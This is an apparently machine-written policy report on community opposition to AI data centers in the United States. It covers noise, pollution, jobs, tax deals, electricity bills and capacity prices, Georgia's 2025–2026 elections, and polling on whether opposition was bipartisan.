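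The usual scale, dBA, also understates low-pitched sound. Tommy Turner explains in *The thousand-dollar line* (2026), a commentary on Virginia's noise rules, that dBA readings subtract about 39 decibels from sound at 31.5 hertz, a very deep hum. Of the 73 local noise rules that could apply to data centers in the state, 40 set no numerical limit, and only eight mention a hum or other tone. Loudoun County staff estimated in 2016 that regulating such tones would cost $1,000 for software and training, but warned that it might put the county at a disadvantage in attracting data centers. The county decided not to regulate the tones. Some Virginia residents have since tried to block the hum by sealing their windows, some with mattresses, according to IBTimes UK's *Virginia Neighbours Are Sealing Windows With Mattresses Against A Data Centre*.

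Some opponents exaggerate the noise, though. One claim on social media was that data centers expose nearby homes to 96 decibels around the clock. *Data Center Noise and Infrasound*, by the city of Linn Valley, Kansas, calls this misleading because such readings come from beside the machines or inside equipment rooms. It also found no good evidence that infrasound, which is too low-pitched for most people to hear, makes neighbors of data centers ill. Researchers have linked low-frequency noise to annoyance and poor sleep, but few have measured it in homes near data centers.

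Officials there still wanted strict rules. Their draft ordinance would limit noise at the nearest home to 55 dBA by day and 45 at night, and require large data centers to be at least 1,000 feet from homes, according to the City of Linn Valley. Developers can meet limits like these with quieter fans, walls and more distance, so a town can often prevent noise problems if it acts before construction. Turner suggests measuring the background sound first, which would cost a few thousand dollars. Without that measurement, nobody can show later how much louder a neighborhood has become.

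### Air pollution and the dispute in Memphis

Based on figures from Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, a diesel generator without pollution controls emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide, which irritates the lungs, as natural gas generation does for the same amount of electricity. Developers can fairly reply that backup generators run for only a small part of the year, but a large campus may have dozens of them, so the testing schedule matters to people who live next door.

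On-site gas turbines are a more serious concern because they can run all the time. Developers increasingly build their own power plants where the grid can't supply power quickly. An acoustics expert said in the Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods* that these plants are often at least as noisy as the data center itself.

The best-known dispute over turbines is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI set up its Colossus data center in 122 days in 2024. NPR reported that September that it had started without some of its environmental permits. Local regulators had treated its gas turbines as temporary equipment, and the county health department approved a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Two Black-led groups, Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green, fought the project over its pollution and the lack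 of public oversight.

Mahoney traces much of the national movement to that fight. He describes it as part of a longer struggle over who benefits from industry and who has to live beside it. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told him, "They're choosing marginalized and predominantly Black communities to build data centers."

Whether this is true nationally depends on which data centers are counted. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) covers 550 sites under EPA regulation, just under a tenth of the US total. About 4 million people live within a mile of one. They are disproportionately people of color and breathe dirtier air than the national median, but they are not usually poorer. The pollution figures include all sources in the area, such as traffic, so they don't show how much comes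 from data centers. In Washington State, more than half of data centers are in areas with environmental-justice concerns, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*.

A larger study, however, found no consistent tendency to build data centers in poorer areas or in areas with more residents of color. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) matched 5,105 existing and planned campuses to the neighborhoods around them. On average, the neighborhoods around data centers opening between 2010 and 2027 have a somewhat smaller share of white residents than other neighborhoods, but in many years the difference is not statistically significant. Around those planned for 2028 to 2030, the white share is higher than elsewhere.

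This change probably reflects a move out of cities. Neighborhoods around data centers that opened from 2010 to 2023 had about 4,000 people per square mile, compared with about 1,000 around those planned for 2026 to 2030. Davis's claim therefore fits some important cases, including Memphis, better than the industry's current plans. Building new data centers mostly in whiter areas also wouldn't help people who already live beside older ones.

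The claim about the movement's origins also needs qualification, because Loudoun County was discussing data center noise eight years before Colossus, and Ohio's campaign began when rural residents learned of land purchases in Mt. Orab. The Memphis groups probably did more to draw national attention to on-site power plants than to start the local campaigns in Ohio.

### Farmland and open space

Data centers do displace farmland, and the loss is easy to see locally. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list a 1,200-acre Amazon campus on farmland in New Carlisle, Indiana, and two Nebraska sites of about 900 acres each, one for Meta and one for Google. The contested Digital Gateway project in Prince William County, Virginia, would take 2,100 acres of rural land.

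New power lines also take land. Those planned for Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, which includes Port Washington, could affect between 1,120 and 3,800 acres, mostly farmland. Farmers can usually keep planting beneath power lines, so the loss is smaller than if the same acreage were built on.

Nobody seems to have a national total for the farmland that data centers have replaced, but the amount is small compared with the country's roughly 880 million acres of farms. A thousand new campuses of 1,000 acres each would take about 0.1% of that land. The complaint makes more sense locally, where 1,000 acres may be several families' farms and the view from many homes.

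Developers often reply that they build on only part of a site, as Vantage planned to do in Port Washington. They can also use old industrial land. Closed coal plants attract data centers because the power lines are already there, according to NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*. It also describes a study which found that 97.5% of 4,283 data centers were in metropolitan areas or the areas around smaller cities.

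That figure does not settle the argument over farmland, because metropolitan areas generally consist of whole counties, including their fields. Augusta Township's farmland, for example, is in the Ann Arbor metropolitan area. Building on old industrial sites avoids the loss of farmland but can still draw opposition, as the vote in Janesville showed.

### Jobs

A data center needs many workers during construction and few afterward. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* compared Texas counties before and after data centers opened. Each opening added about 195 jobs in nonresidential construction, but the paper found no statistically reliable increase in information jobs, the category that includes data center work. It also cites an earlier estimate for a Nebraska data center of 154 workers a year during construction and 37 once it was running.

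Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* is a little more favorable. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright studied about 1,500 data centers and used 52 canceled projects for comparison, because the places that attract data centers were often already growing quickly. A typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs after its first large data center opened. Wages did not change, while home prices rose 2% to 5%. Some news reports still give higher figures from an earlier version, including wage gains of 3% to 4%, which Bahar and Wright have since revised.

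The best evidence for supporters of data centers comes from a study of US counties from 1995 to 2020. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth in data centers increased total employment, the number of businesses and residents' income. The gains in construction were largest in the early years, and house prices also rose. But the data end before the largest AI campuses were built, and those cost far more and may not employ many more people.

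Higher house prices help homeowners and hurt people who want to buy. Both studies measured prices over wide areas, so they don't show that a house next to a data center gains value. That house could lose value even if the county's average rises.

Few of the mayors interviewed in Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* promised many permanent jobs. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expected 150 to 200. That many would help a town of that size if local people got them. Building a large campus can also provide construction work for years. Still, the residents who complain are right that a billion-dollar project will bring few lasting jobs.

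### Taxes and the Piqua deal

Data centers can bring in a lot of tax revenue because their buildings and equipment are expensive. A single hyperscale campus may be among a county's largest taxpayers. However, governments often give up much of this revenue to attract data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings.

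Under Piqua's deal with Meta, the payments that replace property tax start at $1.47 million a year for the two buildings together, or about 0.15% of the project's cost of roughly $1 billion.

A full tax bill would probably have been several times larger. Commercial property taxes in Ohio are often close to 2% of a property's market value. Ohio doesn't tax servers as property, so much of the $1 billion might be exempt anyway. But if only a quarter of it counted as taxable land and buildings, the bill would be about $5 million a year. The city and other local bodies would then be giving up around $3.5 million annually. (This is a rough estimate, and the payments could rise later.)

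Piqua's deal also looks poor next to what other places expected. Monterey Park's project documents promised about $5 million a year from a 50 MW building, or $100,000 per megawatt. Batavia, Illinois, expected $800,000 a year in property tax from 20 MW, or $40,000 per megawatt. If Piqua's data center drew 160 MW, as its floor area suggests, its payments would be only about $9,000 per megawatt. The gap is very wide, although the comparison is loose because these figures cover different taxes.

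Piqua's officials could reply that the fields on Farrington Road paid much less than $1.47 million, which is almost certainly true. Meta also pledged $8 million for emergency services, equal to a little over five years of the initial payments. The officials could add that Meta might have gone elsewhere without an exemption. That is more doubtful, because Brookings found that tax incentives amount to only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers. Companies choose those locations mainly for power, land and fiber-optic connections. A company might still choose between two similar towns based on a tax break, so a town may feel it has to offer one even if the state as a whole gains nothing.

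### Secrecy

Residents in many places said officials had made the important decisions before anyone told them about the project. The record in several towns supports them. Harwood's mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement before residents had heard of the campus there, and Piqua did not name Meta until nine months after signing agreements for the project.

Officials held some of the votes openly, including the 2024 vote that made data centers a permitted use in Piqua. But residents had little reason to attend a meeting about a zoning category when they didn't know a company might want to use it.

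Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy while they are assembling land. If landowners learn that a very rich company needs their fields, they can raise the price, and competitors may try to buy the site. The case for hiding the company's name is much weaker when a council is voting on tax breaks or annexation, because residents need to know who will be making the promises.

Giving residents a formal role does not always solve the problem. Prince William County asked a group of residents to work with acoustics experts on new noise limits. According to Turner, the county then raised all 18 recommended limits by 6 decibels, which allows about four times as much sound energy. Three weeks after one member criticized a county official in the press, the board dissolved the group through an item that was not on the published agenda.

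Small towns may have particular trouble getting good terms. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues point out that the sparsely populated places where companies now plan to build probably have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with the companies. A nondisclosure agreement can make this worse, since it may prevent officials from asking residents or neighboring towns for help.

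## Do data centers raise household electricity bills, and how did that affect Georgia's elections?

Many people who voted against data centers expected a data center to raise their electricity bills. A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on what it pays and what the utility has to build for it. Most studies of the years up to 2024 find that data centers had little effect on household rates or lowered them slightly. Since June 2025, they have clearly raised costs in PJM, the power market that covers Ohio and all or part of 12 other states. Georgia is outside that market, and bills there had risen mostly for other reasons by the time voters turned against the officials who set them.

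### How one customer changes other people's bills

A utility's fuel costs rise when it sells more electricity, but its power plants, lines and substations cost about the same however much people use them. State regulators let most utilities recover both costs through rates, along with a profit on their investments. A new customer that uses spare capacity takes on a share of the fixed costs, so everyone else can pay less. But if the utility has to build more plants or lines and the new customer doesn't cover their full cost, other customers usually pay the rest.

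Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. Its plants and lines cost $1 billion a year and its fuel costs $300 million, so it charges an average of $130 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $117. Now suppose a new data center would use 2 million megawatt-hours a year, a steady demand of about 230 MW. To serve it, the utility would have to spend another $150 million a year on plants and lines and $60 million on fuel, or $210 million in total.

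| Data center's rate (per megawatt-hour) | Data center pays | Cost of serving it | Effect on other customers | Household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $160 million | $210 million | They pay $50 million more | $121.50 |
| $120 | $240 million | $210 million | They pay $30 million less | $114.30 |

The building and its costs are the same in both rows. At $80, a rate that a large factory might get, the household pays $4.50 more a month. At $120 it pays $2.70 less, and the break-even rate is $105.

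The effect on bills also depends on whether the utility has spare capacity. If it already had enough plants and lines, it would need only extra fuel, and even the $80 rate would cut the household's bill by $9. But if the utility builds for a data center that never opens, the other customers owe $150 million a year for equipment they don't need, or $13.50 a month for this household. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, warned that this could happen if the data center business suffers large losses.

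### Capacity prices in PJM

Many utilities in PJM do not own the power plants that supply their customers, so they depend on regional markets. In the capacity market, PJM pays plant owners to be available in a future year. It normally holds capacity auctions three years ahead and uses a demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy.

Power plants that sell capacity in an auction generally all get the same price, so a new customer can pay for its own capacity in full and still raise everyone else's costs. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW at $40,000 per megawatt for the year, or $4 billion. New data centers add 5,000 MW, and the price rises to $60,000 because only more expensive plants are left. The data centers pay $300 million, but existing customers now pay $6 billion. Most of the extra $2 billion goes to plants that would have been available anyway.

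Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates what each auction would have cost without existing and forecast data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. The largest amount, $9.33 billion, came from the auction for the year that began in June 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). For the following year, Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) put the amount at $7.27 billion, which made that auction 82% more expensive. A price cap held down later costs. Utility Dive reported that without it, the auction for the year starting in June 2027 would have cost another $9.9 billion.

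Much of this money is for data centers that do not exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) describes a report in which the monitor found that forecasts of unbuilt data centers raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4%. The association's members buy a lot of electricity and want lower prices, but the figures come from the monitor.

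From January to July 2026, wholesale power cost a total of $116.53 per megawatt-hour, of which data centers added $10.48, or 9%, through the capacity market, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). If a utility passed on the full amount, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay a little over $9 more each month. The actual increase varies because some utilities own power plants and earn capacity payments themselves. Utility Dive (2026) noted that the estimate also leaves out any effect on energy prices and transmission costs.

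Data centers do not explain most of the year's increase, however. Wholesale power cost about $37 more per megawatt-hour than in the same months of 2025, and energy prices accounted for about $24 of that. In January, when Winter Storm Fern hit the region, the total cost reached $191 per megawatt-hour, about twice that of most other months. Another large contributor was a penalty price that applies when a power line is overloaded and no other plant can relieve it. PJM often triggers the penalty by lowering the line's official limit, and the monitor considers about 94% of those cases incorrect. Data centers probably added to some overloads, such as those in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" on May 26.

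There is also a dispute over why the capacity market is so tight. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* says PJM fell about 6,500 MW short of its requirement because of both surging data center demand and global supply-chain problems. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, also blames obstacles outside the market for slowing the arrival of new power plants. PJM expects peak summer demand to grow by 17% between 2026 and 2030. If developers could build power plants as quickly as data centers, the same growth would raise prices much less.

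The July auction set capacity prices for the 12 months from June 2028, according to *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* (Egan, 2026). The bans Ohio towns passed in November therefore cannot lower those prices before mid-2029, although canceled projects could reduce the forecasts for later auctions.

### What national studies found

Outside PJM, most of the evidence links growing electricity use to lower prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared states between 2019 and 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by an energy consulting firm, says that the laboratory's more recent work found a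 similar pattern everywhere except PJM.

The average US price of electricity was only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2019 after inflation, and most of that increase came in the last year, according to the laboratory's July update (Utility Dive, 2026). Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates rose 33% and industrial rates 27%, but this gap doesn't show that households were paying for data centers. Ryan Wiser, one of the laboratory's researchers, subtitled his presentation *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) "It could go either way: it's not preordained!"

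Comparing states can mislead because companies may build data centers where power is already cheap. *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026), a paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, uses statistical methods to correct for that choice. It finds that data centers modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024.

A Georgia Tech working paper compared county electricity prices in the three years before and after a data center opened. Residential prices rose by about 3.6% in counties that share a utility with few other counties, where an effect is easiest to detect. Elsewhere the results were weaker or not statistically significant, possibly because a large utility spreads its costs over many counties.

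Researchers at Rutgers (2026) dealt with that problem by grouping household bills by utility, because regulators set rates for each utility. They found no statistically significant effect. Bills rose by about $0.35 a month when every utility counted equally, and fell by about $2 when utilities with more households were given more weight. Some estimates from a different part of the study showed higher bills four or five years after a data center opened, but few data centers had been open that long, and the researchers found no clear delayed increase when they looked at whole utilities.

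Crowded power lines can raise costs sooner. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California measured wholesale prices at the points where data centers connect to the grid. *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, a think tank's paper, reports that congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after the first data center opened at a point. A household that paid the full amount would spend about $2 more a month, but a local wholesale price usually makes up only a small part of a utility's costs.

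These findings conflict less than they seem to. Until about 2024, data centers were smaller and many utilities had spare capacity, so utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. PJM is now short of capacity, and each additional megawatt is expensive. The older studies are good evidence that data centers don't always raise bills, but they provide little evidence about what happens when one customer asks for more than 1,000 MW and the utility has to build several power plants.

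### What large-load tariffs cover

A large-load tariff is meant to put a data center in the second row of the table above instead of the first. It usually sets a long contract and a minimum monthly payment, so the customer has to pay even if it uses less power than it requested. Dominion Energy, the largest utility in Virginia, is introducing a class called GS-5 for customers of 25 MW or more. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity.

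E3's *What Dominion’s Residential Rates Would Have Been Without Data Centers* (2026) found that customers on this tariff paid more than it cost to serve them in most of the scenarios it modeled. CloudHQ, a data center developer, sponsored that study. An earlier E3 study, which is harder to dismiss as an industry result because it was done for the Virginia legislature's auditors, found no evidence that data centers had shifted costs to households in the past.

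But a tariff only controls what one utility charges its own customer, so it doesn't reduce the higher capacity price that everyone in PJM pays. Large technology companies promised in March to protect other customers from these costs, but Bowring said they could not keep the promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction. In the earlier example, a separate auction would keep existing customers' price at $40,000.

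A tariff may also fail to cover regional power lines, whose costs PJM shares among many utilities. And a gas plant can run for 40 years, so if a customer leaves when its 14-year contract ends, others may have to pay most of the debt. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University literature review, concludes that future prices will depend heavily on how well regulators apply these protections. It also describes conflicting incentives for utilities, which earn more profit when they build more.

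### Why Georgia's bills rose

Georgia had none of the 41 ballot measures, although metro Atlanta had more data center space under construction than anywhere else in the country. Georgia is one of the few states that elect their utility regulators, so voters could respond through those elections instead. The five members of its Public Service Commission decide what Georgia Power, the state's largest electric company, can charge.

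The commission, then entirely Republican, approved six rate increases in three years, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill (Swartz 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Two of the six paid for new reactors at Plant Vogtle, a nuclear station near Augusta, and added about $14 a month to a typical bill, by the company's figures. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and the project cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. A fuel increase in June 2023, mostly to recover the cost of expensive natural gas, added about $16. The remaining $13 or so came from three annual increases in base rates, which pay for the company's plants and grid.

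Data centers can account for only a small part of the increase in bills. The reactors were under construction long before the AI boom, and gas prices rose after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some of the base-rate money may have paid for grid work that data centers needed, but customers were not yet paying for the company's main expansion to serve them.

The expansion, which the commission approved in December 2025, adds about 10,000 MW of capacity, much of it from natural gas and most of it for data centers. The commission's staff had warned that the plan could add $20 or more to a household's monthly bill. Georgia Power replied that revenue from data centers would more than cover the cost. Earlier in 2025, the commission had changed its rules to let the company charge customers that use more than 100 MW the full cost of serving them.

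In August 2026, Georgia Power announced a deal to supply an OpenAI data center in Savannah that would need 3,200 MW, roughly what 2.6 million homes use. The company promised $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical bill, which means the bill would be $15 lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026). If other costs added $20, customers would still pay $5 more. This is a weaker promise than the one described in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026), which reported that, by the company's account, the deal would take $15 a month off a typical bill.

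Customers cannot check the figure because the public version of the contract left out the prices, construction costs and terms of service. The company released a summary only after it had confirmed the deal.

### The 2025 elections to the commission

Georgia held elections for two seats on the commission in November 2025, after a voting rights lawsuit had delayed them for years. Democrats Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson beat Republican incumbents with more than 60% of the vote each. No Democrat had won a statewide election for a state office in Georgia since 2006.

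The 2025 result is fairly good evidence that electricity bills influenced votes. The races were the only statewide ones on the ballot, and close observers described them as referendums on power bills. Still, Atlanta was electing a mayor that day, which brought out Democratic voters, and Democrats did well in other states too. The bills also reflected the costs of the Vogtle nuclear plant and fuel much more than those of data centers.

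Georgia Power had already agreed to freeze its base rates through 2028, and it lowered bills slightly in the summer of 2026, but people were still angry. At the commission's hearings, speakers criticized commissioners over secret data center contracts and the gas expansion, and officials removed some speakers from the room.

### The 2026 races

Hubbard had won only a one-year term, so he had to run again in 2026, against Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had unseated. Tricia Pridemore, a Republican commissioner, gave up her seat to run for Congress. She lost and now works for a company that builds data centers. Shelia Edwards, a Democrat, and Josh Tolbert, a Republican, ran to replace her.

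Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races. Industry supporters put over $3 million toward helping Tolbert, and climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates. The climate groups argued that gas and coal were pushing up bills, linking the data center expansion to what households already paid. Hubbard and Edwards both won, and Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027.

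Data centers were also an issue in the race for governor. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee and a former mayor of Atlanta, called for a statewide pause on building them. Her Republican opponent, Rick Jackson, wrote in *Georgians must have voice on whether data centers come to their communities* (2026) that the state should not force data centers on cities and counties that did not want them, and that it needed assurances that the centers would pay for themselves.

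Brian Kemp, the departing Republican governor, was the industry's main defender. *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future* (Bluestein, 2026) reports that he supported the tax breaks and new construction. In June, according to *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia* (Hallas, 2026), he attacked Bottoms's position as a moratorium on growth and said that poor parts of the state were begging for the jobs.

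The candidates' own finances became a campaign issue. In September, Bottoms demanded that Jackson sell his data center investments, but she also had past dealings with the industry, according to Bluestein (2026) in *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry*. *Growth of data centers becomes a defining issue of the midterms* (Rocha, 2026) reports that other candidates in both parties faced questions about their interests.

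Candidates for the legislature had to explain its record on data centers. Lawmakers began the 2026 session with proposals for moratoriums and for ending the data center tax breaks, which were expected to cost $2.5 billion that year, according to a state report. *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026) reports that none of the proposals passed. *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (Hansen, 2026) reports that Republicans had blocked attempts to pause the tax breaks two years in a row.

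Bottoms beat Jackson and became the first Democrat to win the governorship in more than 20 years (Rocha, 2026, *Keisha Lance Bottoms will be Georgia’s next governor in historic win*). Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff won reelection against Mike Collins. Democrats won all ten statewide races and took a majority in the state House for the first time since 2004.

### What Georgia voters told pollsters

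In an October poll by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 61% of likely voters opposed building more data centers for AI in Georgia (Donastorg, 2026, *AJC poll*). Opposition was 79% among Democrats and 47% among Republicans. Opponents were mainly concerned about the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and the use of water and electricity. The poll reached 1,000 likely voters by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.1 points.

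Michael Fleming, a lifelong Democrat from Douglasville, west of Atlanta, disagreed. He told Donastorg, "I'm for the data centers," but only with regulation. His position was close to Jackson's, but a voter like him could oppose a statewide pause and still choose Bottoms for other reasons.

Brionté McCorkle, who heads the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters, told Hansen that dislike of data centers stood in for worries about the cost of living. She said voters saw billionaires making money while they themselves struggled to pay their bills. That is plausible, but her group campaigned for the Democratic commissioners on this theme. The poll only partly supports her claim, because opponents of data centers had concerns well beyond electricity prices.

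The same poll suggests that opposition to data centers did not translate directly into votes. *Georgia voters share thoughts on race for governor, US Senate and issues* (Sabetai and Minshew, 2026) reported a close race for governor and a lead for Ossoff. Bottoms wanted a pause, and three in five voters opposed new construction, so she should have been well ahead if data centers had decided people's votes. Many Republicans who disliked data centers evidently still preferred Jackson, who had promised local control.

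A national swing toward the Democrats explains more of the 2026 results. Nearly six in ten likely voters thought the country was on the wrong track, and most disapproved of President Trump (Bluestein, 2026, *Angry voters put Georgia’s GOP grip to the test, AJC poll says*). Democrats also won the office of agriculture commissioner, which has no say over electricity rates. Hubbard and Edwards might well have won without any dispute over data centers.

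### What the new commission can change

Voters who blamed data centers for the $43 were mostly wrong about the cause, but they had good reason to worry about later bills. If OpenAI and other companies build what they have planned and pay enough, Georgia households may benefit from the extra revenue. If the demand does not appear, Georgia will be like the invented utility with an unused power plant, and the size of the loss will depend on contracts that the public cannot read.

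Hubbard plans to start with hearings on why bills are high and how to reduce them. The new majority also intends to examine Georgia Power's gas expansion, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*. Chris Womack, who runs the utility's parent, Southern Company, said the rate freeze and the benefits of growth gave the company a strong case to present to the new majority.

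Bills will take longer to fall because the commission has already approved the 10,000 MW of new capacity and customers will be paying for Vogtle for decades. Kristin Phillips, who studies the commission at Emory University, told the climate news site Grist that she expected its decisions to change at once but household bills to follow more slowly.

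## Was the opposition bipartisan?

Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters opposed data centers near their homes, though the Democratic majority was larger. In Congress, however, data centers divided the parties more than any other AI issue. Few voters of either party chose a candidate mainly because of data centers.

### Results in Republican and Democratic places

Ballots are secret, so election returns cannot show directly how Republicans and Democrats voted on a data center measure. But when one side wins by a wide enough margin, it must have had support from both parties, and arithmetic gives the minimum support from each.

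The clearest case of bipartisan opposition is Morgan County, in west-central Illinois, which held a countywide advisory vote in November. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the restrictive side won 88% of more than 10,000 ballots. Donald Trump won about 65% of the county's vote in 2024.

Suppose 10,000 people answered the question, 6,500 of them were Trump voters, and 1,200 people opposed the restriction. Even if all 1,200 had voted for Trump, the other 5,300 Trump voters, or 82%, must have backed the restriction.

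Voters in 2026 may have been less Republican than voters in 2024, but that makes little difference. Even if Trump voters cast only half of the ballots, at least 76% of them backed the restriction. Likewise, if Democrats cast a third of the ballots, at least 64% of them backed it.

The table uses the same method for seven places. Its party figures are approximate 2024 presidential election results for the whole county surrounding each place.

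| Place | County's 2024 winner | Restrictive share | Minimum support among the winner's voters | Any group above this size had a restrictive majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | Trump, 65% | 88% | 82% | 24% of voters |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Trump, 75% | 80% | 73% | 40% |
| Trenton, Ohio | Trump, 62% | 80% | 68% | 40% |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Trump, 75% | 77% | 69% | 46% |
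| Alhambra, California | Harris, 65% | 83% | 74% | 34% |
| Monterey Park, California | Harris, 65% | 88% | 82% | 24% |
| Augusta Township, Michigan | Harris, 70% | 90% | 86% | 20% |

A city or township can vote quite differently from its county. Augusta Township is much more rural than Ann Arbor, which supplies many of Washtenaw County's Democratic votes, so 70% is probably too high for the township. The last column avoids this problem because it depends only on the result of the measure. In Augusta Township, if a party's voters cast more than a fifth of the ballots, most of them must have voted to cancel the rezoning. Each major party's voters almost certainly cast more than that.

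Close results are much weaker evidence of bipartisan opposition. Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning with only 53% of 627 votes, the narrowest margin of the night by Lundry's count. Trump won about 80% of the vote in Adams County, which includes the township. If the township's voters had the same makeup, the measure could have passed with support from only 41% of Trump voters, provided everyone else voted for it. Without zoning, residents had no means of influencing a developer's plans for a data center on the site of a former power station. But zoning also restricts how everyone else can use their land, so some conservatives who disliked the data center may have voted against it.

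(Lundry, who built the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot, also gives fuller totals than the early reports did. The restrictive side's median result was about 77%, and its share of all votes was 73%, so the 77% that Mahoney published as a share of voters was probably the median. The tracker now lists 47 November measures, including seven moratorium votes in Maine, where Ballotpedia counted only four measures of any kind.)

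Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that he saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that restricted data centers (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The returns above fit that view. Nick Owens, an attorney with Conserve Ohio, went further, telling the news service Stateline that people were "putting partisan differences aside" (Whalen), but his group's campaign depends on attracting voters from both parties.

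### What polls found in each party

Polls can ask people about their party directly. They generally found majorities against local data centers in both parties, with Democrats more opposed.

| Poll | Date (2026) | People surveyed | Finding | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | Americans | 71% opposed an AI data center in their area | Broad agreement |
| Wisconsin poll | Spring | Wisconsin voters | 69% said costs outweighed benefits | 62% of Republicans, 69% of independents, 77% of Democrats |
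| Politico/Public First | July | Americans | Opposition to a data center within 3 miles of home | 33% of Trump voters, 53% of Harris voters |
| Bowling Green State University | October | Ohioans | 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction | Not given |
| CBS News exit poll | November | Midterm voters | 76% opposed a data center in their community | 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents, 87% of Democrats |

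The Gallup figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026), an opinion piece that describes the agreement as broad but gives no numbers for each party. Whalen also did not report a party breakdown for the University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, in which only 11% supported a local AI data center. The other 89% were not necessarily opposed, since some may have had no opinion.

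MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) gives the Wisconsin figures but does not name the pollster. The question was about costs and benefits, so a respondent could say the costs were greater and still accept a data center that paid more tax or used less water.

Trapnell reported the Ohio poll without a party breakdown, but the method used for Morgan County gives a rough minimum for Republican support. Trump won 55% of Ohio's vote in 2024. Even if everyone who did not favor the temporary ban was a Trump voter, 47% of Trump voters (26 of the 55 points) must have favored it. Republican support for a halt was therefore at least close to half, and probably well above it, since some Democrats must have opposed the ban.

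Lundry reports the CBS results, which are the best national evidence because they cover people who actually voted. CBS found that 76% of voters opposed local data centers, including majorities of urban, suburban and rural voters. In two other surveys of midterm voters, NBC News also found 76% opposed, and the AP Voter Poll found about three-quarters opposed, with majorities in both red and blue states.

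The main evidence against a bipartisan consensus is the Politico poll. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that opposition had grown faster among Democrats, and that only a third of Trump voters said they would oppose a data center within 3 miles of home. The other two-thirds did not necessarily want one, since Politico's polling that summer found 41% opposed and 24% in support overall, with about a third on neither side. The campaign may have persuaded some of them to take a side by November, and the exit polls may have made it harder to give a neutral answer.

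The 25-point gap between the parties in the CBS poll is much larger than the difference Persily saw between places. This may be because developers have been looking for land in rural areas, which mostly vote Republican. Republicans who live next to a proposed campus may oppose it as strongly as Democrats do, while Republicans with no project nearby lower the party's national figure.

People in the two parties could also oppose data centers for different reasons. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, an Associated Press report by Levy (2026), describes conservative farmers and ranchers on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity challenged permits for wells to supply Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer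 and Republican candidate for county commission there, said farmers and ranchers feared for their water rights.

### How much the wording and the location mattered

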